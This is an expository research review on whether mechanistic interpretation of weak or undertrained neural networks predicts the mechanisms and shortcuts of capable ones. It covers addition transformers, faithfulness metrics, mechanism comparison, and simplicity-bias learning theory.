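# Whether interpreting an underperforming model reveals the shortcuts a capable model would use

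## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers examine and alter the calculations inside a neural network to find out how it arrives at its answers. They often study networks that do a task badly because the networks are small, early in training or otherwise limited. In these networks they frequently find a crude rule that gets some answers right and others wrong. They then want to know whether a stronger network uses the same rule for the same task.

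Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a very small network to add five-digit numbers. It processes each column of digits separately and makes mistakes when a carry has to pass through several columns in a row, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that this network is 99% accurate. They then trained 46 networks, nearly all of them deeper, on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of these made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. Someone who had studied only the first network would have correctly predicted how the better ones add each column but not how they carry.

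In this report, a model is weak if it does a given task badly and capable if it does the same task well. These labels depend on the task. For example, the first addition network is weak at long carries but capable of adding 11111 + 22222.

Researchers are drawn to weak models because they take little compute to train. The deeper addition networks have about ten million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and most of them train in under an hour on one graphics processor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists poor scaling to large models among the main limits of mechanistic analysis. So researchers tend to apply conclusions from small models to large ones, often without checking that they hold. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when someone identifies a mechanism in GPT-2 Small, an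 old OpenAI language model, we typically do not know whether GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, has it too.

Researchers differ about how far to extrapolate, even on addition. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a modular add-then-carry method in two-layer networks and suggestive evidence of it in three seven-billion-parameter language models. Quirke and colleagues make no claim of transfer because, they say, the largest language models add by different, hybrid methods. Broader comparisons don't settle the question either. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred interpretability tools across 110 pairs of models and found that how much transferred depended on the data used to map one model to the other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models' internal activity is similar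 before the answer takes shape (0.875 on a similarity index) and much less similar afterwards (0.274), and infers that findings about late-layer reasoning probably won't transfer. Similar activity is also only weak evidence that a failing model and a successful one follow the same rule.

### How a network is trained

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on its parameters. Training starts from random parameters. The network receives an example and assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a formula called the loss measures how bad that assignment was. For the addition networks, as for most language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ assigned to the correct answer, $-\ln p$. The loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers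 the loss. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the network's top-ranked answer is correct, is a coarser measure than loss. If the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.05 to 0.4, the loss on that question drops from 3.0 to 0.9, but accuracy stays at zero as long as some wrong answer still ranks higher. A network can therefore change a lot internally while its accuracy stays the same. To follow such changes, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

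Nearly all the language models in this field are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (a word, part of a word, or a single digit) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that list in two steps. Attention heads bring information from one position to another; in the addition network, this is how the two digits of a column come together. Then a block of neurons, simple units that each compute one number, transforms the information within each position. Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

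$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of the attention heads and the neurons in layer $k$. Because the model adds these contributions together, a researcher can delete or swap one and still run the rest of the calculation.

The mechanism behind a behaviour is the internal computation that causes it. A circuit describes a mechanism as a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task.

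### How researchers test a claim about a mechanism

An attention head that always draws on the two digits of one column may well be helping to add them. To test this, a researcher can ablate the head, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do.

The first addition network has one layer and three heads. When Quirke and Barez averaged out the third head, the loss on problems without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7, worse than the 2.3 expected from guessing evenly among ten digits. Averaging out either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, so the third head evidently adds the digits in the column. According to Quirke and Barez, the second head detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to exactly nine, and the first head detects whether the column beyond that produces a carry.

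The later paper gives a simpler rule for the same network, in which it adds one only when the neighbouring column reaches ten by itself. Its example of a resulting failure is 555 + 446, which the network answers as 0901. The simpler rule produces that answer, while the fuller one would give 0001. But the reported 99% success rate fits the fuller rule much better, because on random five-digit problems the fuller rule would fail about 1.4% of the time and the simpler one about 17%. So even for a network this small, it is somewhat uncertain exactly which rule the weak model follows.

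Ablation is imprecise because one component may carry several kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the alternative, activation patching, with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names, since the prompts differ in nothing else. Repeating the swap for every component shows where that information is.

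Patching can run in either direction. Putting values from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components the behaviour depends on, while putting normal values into an altered run shows which components are enough to restore it. The results differ when components back each other up, because the model can lose one and still answer correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components made up for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution.

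This kind of redundancy complicates comparisons between weak and capable models. In the accurate addition networks, Quirke and colleagues found that only groups of components were necessary, not any single component. An ablation that severely impairs a weak model could therefore barely affect a capable one, even if both follow the same rule. The choice of prompts matters just as much, because a patching result holds only for the kind of prompt used to obtain it, and prompts without long carries will not reveal the mechanism that handles long carries. Faithfulness is a further measurement of how much of the behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces by itself.

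### Heuristics and shortcuts

A heuristic is a simple rule that gives or favours the right answer on only some inputs. "Carry a one if the next column reaches ten" is a heuristic for addition.

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the available data because of a coincidental pattern, and fails when that pattern no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an image classifier that appears to recognise cows. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. An ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so they also tend to show cows on grass.

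The carry heuristic is true of arithmetic but incomplete, and more rules of the same sort can extend it. Combining heuristics can make a model capable. According to an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Quirke and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the sum's size. Neither a rough estimate nor a rule for the last digit can give the exact sum alone, but together they can determine it. Combining shortcuts that depend on the same coincidence doesn't help in this way, because they all fail when the coincidence no longer holds.

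The line between shortcuts and other rules is not perfectly sharp. A network that ignores long carries in arithmetic scores well partly because random numbers seldom produce them. Someone who tested it only on long carries might reasonably call its rule a shortcut.

### Four ways of being weak

Models do badly for different reasons, and the reason affects what their failure can tell us.

An undertrained model is a checkpoint from before the task was learned well. It is the underperforming model most closely related to the capable one, because further training of the same parameters produces the capable model. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones (simplicity bias), so the later rule may build on an early one. In the first addition network, the loss on plain column sums fell before the loss on problems with carries. But training also leaves behind features that don't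 help the capable model. Biderman and colleagues recount the case of neurons that respond to only one class of image. Later work found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, although they had once looked like a promising unit of explanation.

A model that is too small still cannot do the task after it finishes training. Quirke and colleagues tried to improve the one-layer model by adding more long-carry examples and by using four or five heads instead of three. Neither change lowered the loss, and neither did using two layers with two heads. The smallest design that helped significantly had two layers and three heads. A rule found in a model this constrained may be only the best one that fits, and a larger model may be able to use a different method. There is some evidence that size and training time are not interchangeable. Biderman and colleagues report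 that a model's own checkpoints were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. That result concerns memorised text, though, and is not direct evidence about mechanisms.

Some models are weak because researchers hide part of the input. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the hypotheses alone and another on both sentences. The hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset, and the model with both sentences reached 91%. The hypothesis-only model can only use clues in the wording of the hypothesis, so its score proves that such clues exist in the data. It does not show whether a model with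 both sentences relies on them. Sometimes the remaining input contains no usable rule. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them, and the 6.6% came mostly from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

The last kind of weak model had enough size, data and training but still learned a poor solution. Biderman and colleagues describe training runs that differ only in their random starting point but end up in distinct groups, with different internal mechanisms and different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A poor rule from such a run shows what the same training recipe can produce, but the model from a successful run may never have learned that rule.

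### Four possible outcomes

A capable model may still get its answers using a rule that a researcher found in a weak model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that language models given the full input may still rely on the rule a partial-input model uses, depending on the task and the data.

The rule may instead remain as part of a larger mechanism. For example, every accurate addition network that Quirke and colleagues examined computes the column sum as one part of its method.

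The third possibility is that a capable model replaces the shortcut with another method, as the accurate networks do with the simple carry rule. They sort each column into three cases: a carry if the digits sum to ten or more, no carry if they sum to eight or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to nine. An uncertain column produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 446, the units sum to 11 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each sum to nine, so they pass that carry along, which gives the correct answer, 1001.

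Finally, the capable model may use a shortcut that the weak one could not. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, reports that larger models are more prone to several kinds of shortcut. One explanation is that larger models are better at picking up patterns in the examples, including accidental ones. If every review in the prompt that mentions flowers happens to be positive, the larger model is more likely to learn that flowers mean "positive", and studying the smaller model would not reveal this shortcut.

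A single pair of models can show more than one outcome. In the addition networks, the accurate model keeps one sub-rule and replaces another. Some accurate networks also still compute the old carry signal, although the three-way version makes it redundant. Showing that a weak model's rule persists in a capable model therefore requires evidence that the rule causes the capable model's answers, not just that it is present.

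## How a failing model can be interpreted, and how two mechanisms are compared

To show that a rule causes a model's answers, researchers usually look for a circuit and measure its faithfulness. This works reasonably well when the model does the task well, but the measurement becomes unreliable when it does the task badly. That makes it harder to compare a weak model's mechanism with a capable one's.

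### Measuring faithfulness when the model does badly

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a score on the task, typically how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score after ablating everything. $F$ is 1 if the circuit scores as well as the full model and 0 if it scores only as well as the fully ablated model.

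Suppose a capable model scores 0.9 and a weak one 0.1, both score 0 when fully ablated, and each circuit's measured score could be off by 0.05. That error changes $F$ by about 0.06 (0.05/0.9) for the capable model and by 0.5 (0.05/0.1) for the weak one. A circuit that reproduces half of the weak model's performance could therefore appear to reproduce all of it or none. If the error comes from testing too few prompts, it shrinks with the square root of their number, so measuring $F$ as precisely for the weak model would take 81 times as many prompts.

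Using more prompts doesn't reduce errors that come from the ablation itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation, such as which value replaces the original and at which token positions, and reports that small changes in method often alter faithfulness significantly. Suppose that replacing components' outputs with their averages instead of zeros raises the fully ablated score from 0 to 0.05 and changes nothing else. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 would drop to 0.79 in the capable model but to 0.6 in the weak one.

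In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit at each checkpoint that reached 80% of the full model's performance. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the models do badly, are "generally not meaningful".

A model can also score low because strong components work against each other. If one group of components adds 1.0 to the score and another subtracts 0.9, the full model scores 0.1, and a circuit made of only the first group has a faithfulness of 10. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) explains that faithfulness can exceed 1 because of this kind of opposition. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness values of 0.20 and 3.48 for circuits that handle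 two types of garden-path sentence, which readers tend to misread at first. In a weak model, a circuit with very high faithfulness may leave out the components that make the model weak.

A model that is systematically wrong has a negative score, as some language models do for a while when they learn to predict names. Suppose the full model scores −0.5 and the fully ablated one 0. A circuit that makes the same mistake just as strongly has a faithfulness $F$ of 1. One that prefers the right answer, with a score of +0.5, has a faithfulness of −1, and one that is twice as wrong as the model has a faithfulness of 2. A value near 1 still means the circuit behaves like the model, but a higher value now means worse performance on the task. When the model's score passes through zero during training, the denominator is zero and $F$ is undefined.

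Mueller and colleagues summarise faithfulness across circuits of many sizes with two measures. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. If the model is systematically wrong, the circuits that are most wrong would score best on this measure. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. Circuits that behave like the model still score best on it. They suggest using the second measure to explain a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

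Some researchers avoid the division and report the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. But then an empty circuit looks good in a weak model, because its score of 0 is only 0.1 below a model score of 0.1. It is often better to change what $m$ measures. For example, the one-layer addition network from the previous section reportedly answers 555 + 446 with 0901. It may be bad at producing 1001 but very consistent in ranking 0901 above it. If so, scoring that ranking gives a large denominator and a usable measurement, but the researcher must first guess the incorrect rule that the network follows.

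*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that even a precise faithfulness score shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, not that the intact model depends on it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a measure called completeness, the share of performance left after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Like faithfulness, completeness is unreliable for a weak model because calculating it means dividing by the model's tiny score.

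### Analysing only the prompts a model gets right

Mueller and colleagues write that a model should generally do a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful. In the part of their benchmark for finding specific variables inside models, they drop every example where the model answers either the original prompt or an altered version incorrectly. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, answered 65% of their addition problems correctly, so the filter removes at least a third of them for that model.

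Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong makes sense when the model is guessing, because guesses give activation patching no stable behaviour to shift, and averaging over them blurs the results from the other prompts. But the filter also removes systematic errors, which are often the best evidence of which rule a model follows. If the one-layer addition network follows the simple carry rule, the filter drops 555 + 446 and every other problem on which that rule and correct addition disagree. The two rules agree on every remaining problem, so a researcher could find a circuit with perfect faithfulness on those problems and wrongly describe it as a circuit for correct addition.

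A less wasteful approach is to sort the wrong answers by whether a candidate rule predicts them. If the simple carry rule predicts most of the network's errors exactly, those errors are evidence that the network uses the rule, and researchers can study them with patching just as they study right answers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, expects an explanation of a network to account for its failures as well as its successes. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, explaining a network means estimating its actual accuracy from its parameters instead of from test examples. One ten-parameter network has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC found that it multiplies each number by a coefficient before comparing them, and that in some cases the two coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore misjudges pairs that are almost equal.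 ARC's calculation predicts about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so the same explanation covers both why the network works and when it fails.

This standard is very hard to meet. ARC more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432 that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified what several of the larger network's neurons compute and used this to build an even larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they still couldn't derive the original network's accuracy from its parameters. Someone can therefore learn enough from a weak model to build a better one without knowing why the original makes its mistakes.

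### Choosing a level of precision

Hardly anyone tries to explain everything a network does. Dmitry Vaintrob therefore argued in January 2025 that an interpretation only makes sense at a chosen level of precision. At the highest precision, it would have to cover every memorised example and all the noise in the parameters. At the lowest, a table of which words tend to follow which accounts for most of a language model's reduction in loss, but nobody would call it an explanation of the model. A claim that a circuit explains most of a model's behaviour therefore means little unless the researcher also specifies how much detail they are trying to explain.

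Testing whether an explanation generalises to new examples doesn't determine the right level. Vaintrob's example is a quotation from niche fan fiction that fans have posted a few dozen times. A circuit that memorises the quotation could help on both training and test data, but it is much less general than a circuit for facts about Paris.

Vaintrob suggested deliberately making copies of the network with higher loss and repeating the same experiment on them. If an explanation accounts for only part of what the original does but nearly everything a degraded copy does, it may be a complete account of a coarser phenomenon. Vaintrob compared this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break apart, which lets a physicist study the atoms alone.

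Two models with the same loss could be weak in very different ways, depending on how they were produced. Vaintrob proposed degrading a trained model by sampling nearby parameters that give a chosen loss, using a procedure that mixes gradient descent with random noise. In theory, this first removes the circuits that take a lot of information to specify but reduce the loss only a little, such as those for memorised quotations. Early checkpoints may have nearly the opposite weakness, lacking general rules, because training often produces narrow ones first.

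A commenter on the proposal objected that the method works best if circuits improve gradually as a model becomes more capable, but some may appear only beyond a critical size. An algorithm could be simple to describe but need so much computation that small models never use it, while larger ones rely on it. The commenter suggested learning from examples in the prompt as a possible case. If so, an explanation could fit best at one level of capability and then fit worse as a different mechanism takes over. Vaintrob accepted that degradation would probably only partly switch off unwanted behaviour, because the relevant scales are much less cleanly separated in neural networks than in physics.

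I think the objection bears less on degrading a capable model than on extrapolating from a small one.

A degraded copy starts with the capable model's mechanisms and loses some of them, whereas a small or early model may never have had them.

### What makes two mechanisms the same

The strictest way to compare a circuit in a weak model with one in a capable model is to check whether they use the same components. This is usually too strict, because attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, and the same function can end up in different places when one design is trained twice.

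Circuits can differ even within a single model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, continues a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but each worked on the others' inputs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers trained to switch between two rules. So a mismatch between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that a capable model has dropped a weak model's rule.

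A looser way to compare mechanisms is to check whether their components play the same role. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that a claim about one model can carry over to another in some respects but not others. Components may match in what they do, when they appear in training, where they are in the network, how they interact with other components, or what region of the parameter space they occupy. Trott considers a match in what they do the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

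Trott tested when attention heads that attend to the previous token form, and in which layer, using nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. The heads appeared at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, slightly earlier in the larger models, but their layers varied a good deal. A small model would therefore have been a good guide to when these heads form in a larger one, but a poor guide to which layer they form in. This was an easy test, because such heads are simple and useful to almost any language model. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them.

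Two models could also follow the same algorithm with quite different parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test for this without first working out what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they take model A and make variants of it by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether A's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of model B, and repeat the comparison starting from B. If the models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ the number in which the variant is closer, the score is

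$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

This is 1 when the variant wins half of the comparisons and 0 when it wins all of them.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a name-prediction task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia is enough to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

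It is much less clear that the method can compare a failing model with a successful one. All the networks in the first test were at least 96% accurate. Making the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and that is hard to establish in a weak model for the reasons given above. The theory has a similar gap. Sun and Toneva prove a lower limit on the distance between two interpretations:

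$$d_{\text{interp}} \geq \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the difference between the models' internal activity, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are approximation errors, and $\Delta$ is a bound on how far the models' outputs differ. The denominator reflects how sharply internal activity responds to changes in the circuit. When one model fails and the other succeeds, $\Delta$ can be larger than $d_{\text{repr}}$, which makes the lower limit negative, so it rules nothing out. The upper limit also grows with $\Delta$, so it can't establish that the interpretations are close either.

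### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The remaining way to compare two models is by whether they treat new inputs alike, regardless of their parts and algorithms. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals can predict how it treats new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of parentheses. A network could fit the training data perfectly either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal or by checking that the parentheses are properly nested. The two rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which the researchers kept out of training and used as the test.

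All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. Of the 90 networks at each depth, 61 one-layer networks, no two-layer networks and five three-layer networks followed the counting rule on every test string. None of the one-layer networks learned nesting. Someone who had interpreted only those networks would have made a poor prediction about the deeper ones.

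Another 18 one-layer networks judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have been relying on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the negative examples. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to use the same heuristic for a time during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the 18 networks kept it from early training and learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that tends to remove unused circuits. If this explanation is right, a rule found in a weak checkpoint can stop affecting a model's behaviour on familiar inputs and still determine its answers on unfamiliar ones.

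To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings, and 68% of the networks that rejected most of them had such a head. On networks held out from the analysis, the presence of a head ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. Predictions based only on depth, width and weight decay did better, at 95%, but for combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the fitting data, they fell to 54%, compared with 73% for the heads. In a second experiment, on 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions, predictions based on a similar head scored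 76%.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues ablated attention by forcing it to spread evenly over all earlier tokens. This weakened nesting behaviour in networks with one type of head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with another type, so those heads had been suppressing the rule they predicted. Ablating the heads in the question-forming models changed almost nothing. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already found that transformers trained on parentheses can have tidy attention patterns that mislead researchers about how the models work.

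The effect of ablation on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Therefore, even if ablating a weak model's old rule in a capable model has no visible effect on ordinary prompts, the capable model may still contain the rule.

These predictions depended on favourable conditions. The researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and could learn which attention patterns went with each rule by training hundreds of networks. They also predicted each network's behaviour from its own internals, which is easier than predicting a capable model's behaviour from the internals of a weak one.

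## What learning theory says about simple rules and how long they last

Knowing what further training does to the rules a network learns early would make it easier to predict a capable model's shortcuts from a weak model's. Learning theory explains fairly well why networks learn simple rules first. How long those rules last depends on the data, the loss function and the network, and the theory covers only some combinations of these.

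### Why strong patterns come first

The clearest account comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which analyses a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The training data link inputs to outputs through several distinct patterns. In data about living things, for example, one pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The strength $s$ of a pattern measures how closely its inputs and outputs vary together across the data.

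The network represents each pattern with a weight $a$ in the first layer and a weight $b$ in the second, so the pattern's strength inside the network is $u = ab$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, $s - u$. If the two weights start out equal, then

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of time equal to one over the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, and slow again at the end because little error remains. Solving the equation gives the time a pattern takes to grow from $u_0$ to $u$:

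$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u)}$$

At half strength, where $u = s/2$, the fraction simplifies to $(s-u_0)/u_0$. With $u_0 = 0.01$, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half strength after $(\tau/8)\ln 399$, or about $0.75\tau$, and a pattern of strength 1 after $(\tau/2)\ln 99$, or about $2.3\tau$. A checkpoint saved at $1.2\tau$ would have learned about 97% of the strong pattern and 10% of the weak one.

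Interpreting that checkpoint would reveal part of the final mechanism, because the strong pattern stays at full strength while the weak one catches up. So a pattern learned first is not necessarily discarded later. Similarly, Saxe and colleagues show that a network with only $N$ hidden units, too few to learn every pattern, ends up with the $N$ strongest. In this setting, undertrained and undersized networks are weak only because they lack some patterns, and the capable network also has the patterns they learned.

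These are favourable conditions, though. The inputs are uncorrelated, the starting weights are small, and each pattern accounts for a different part of the output, so learning one doesn't change the error on the others. A linear network also can't replace a crude rule with a better nonlinear one. Saxe and colleagues saw similar learning curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

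Nonlinear networks do seem to start simple on more realistic data. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on tasks such as telling the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from the last five. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain:

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

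$I(F;Y)$ is the information that the network's answers $F$ give about the correct labels $Y$. The second term is the information they still give about $Y$ once we know the linear classifier's answers, $L$. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance on this task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels would have explained 31%. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes a similar progression, in which networks first use simple statistics of the inputs and later use higher-order ones.

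The value of $\mu$ then stayed level while the networks went on to fit every training example, and Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the networks retain the linear classifier. This is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it sounds, because $\mu$ equals $I(L;Y) - I(L;Y \mid F)$, and the second term is zero for a network that answers everything correctly. A perfect network would therefore count as fully retaining the linear classifier even if it computed its answers in a different way.

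### How an early rule can block a better one

Each pattern in the linear network accounts for a different part of the task. But a shortcut and a better rule often predict the same label, as when grass and body shape both indicate a cow. Learning one can then remove the training error that would have led the model to learn the other.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. They studied data with two features that each predict the label perfectly. The first needs a single straight cut, while the second has three bands that alternate between the classes. They proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the first feature, and that its weights on the second barely move from their starting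 values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined simplicity bias more generally and established it for the same kind of network.

The bias can be extreme in larger networks too. Shah and colleagues made images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between images had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. They could have learned the vehicles, since one of the same designs reached 95.4% with only the vehicles to learn from. In another test, a single simple feature made a network ignore 249 complex ones.

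Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this kind of blocking to the loss. With two classes and the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class, an example's gradient is proportional to $1-p$. Once a simple feature has raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, $1-p$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. The example's gradient is then fifty times smaller for every parameter, including those that could have learned a second feature from it.

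In their definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the same examples contain both. An earlier theorem in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose training stops when the network is 99% confident on every example of a class, and the weight on the second feature has grown at most a tenth as fast as the weight on the first. If both weights started near zero, the network would be at most about 61% confident on an example that had only the second feature.

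Small changes in the data can decide whether starvation happens. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only one. Training for longer did not make it use the other coordinate, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard forms of regularisation, but a penalty on large outputs did. A weak checkpoint whose shortcut fits all its training data may therefore keep that shortcut however long it trains on the same data.

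The proof covers very wide networks in which training changes the weight on each internal feature but hardly changes the features themselves. It doesn't apply to networks that build a new feature late in training, which may be what happens in grokking.

### Ease of learning against predictive value

Most real shortcuts have exceptions, but a network can rely on a shortcut despite them. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several complex features that were always right. The networks relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, whereas the same designs reached 100% without the simple feature in the data. The networks trained with it scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Memorised exceptions have a low loss, so they do little to move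 the network towards a better rule.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that this result combines. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They made artificial data in which a core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut did so less often but had a larger effect on the input. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically ideal classifier, which would also use the shortcut to some extent.

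Linear networks were close to the ideal. Nonlinear networks relied too much on the shortcut if it was available enough, even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones on the same data. Capable models are often deeper than weak ones, so researchers who study a shallow model could underestimate how much a capable one relies on a shortcut.

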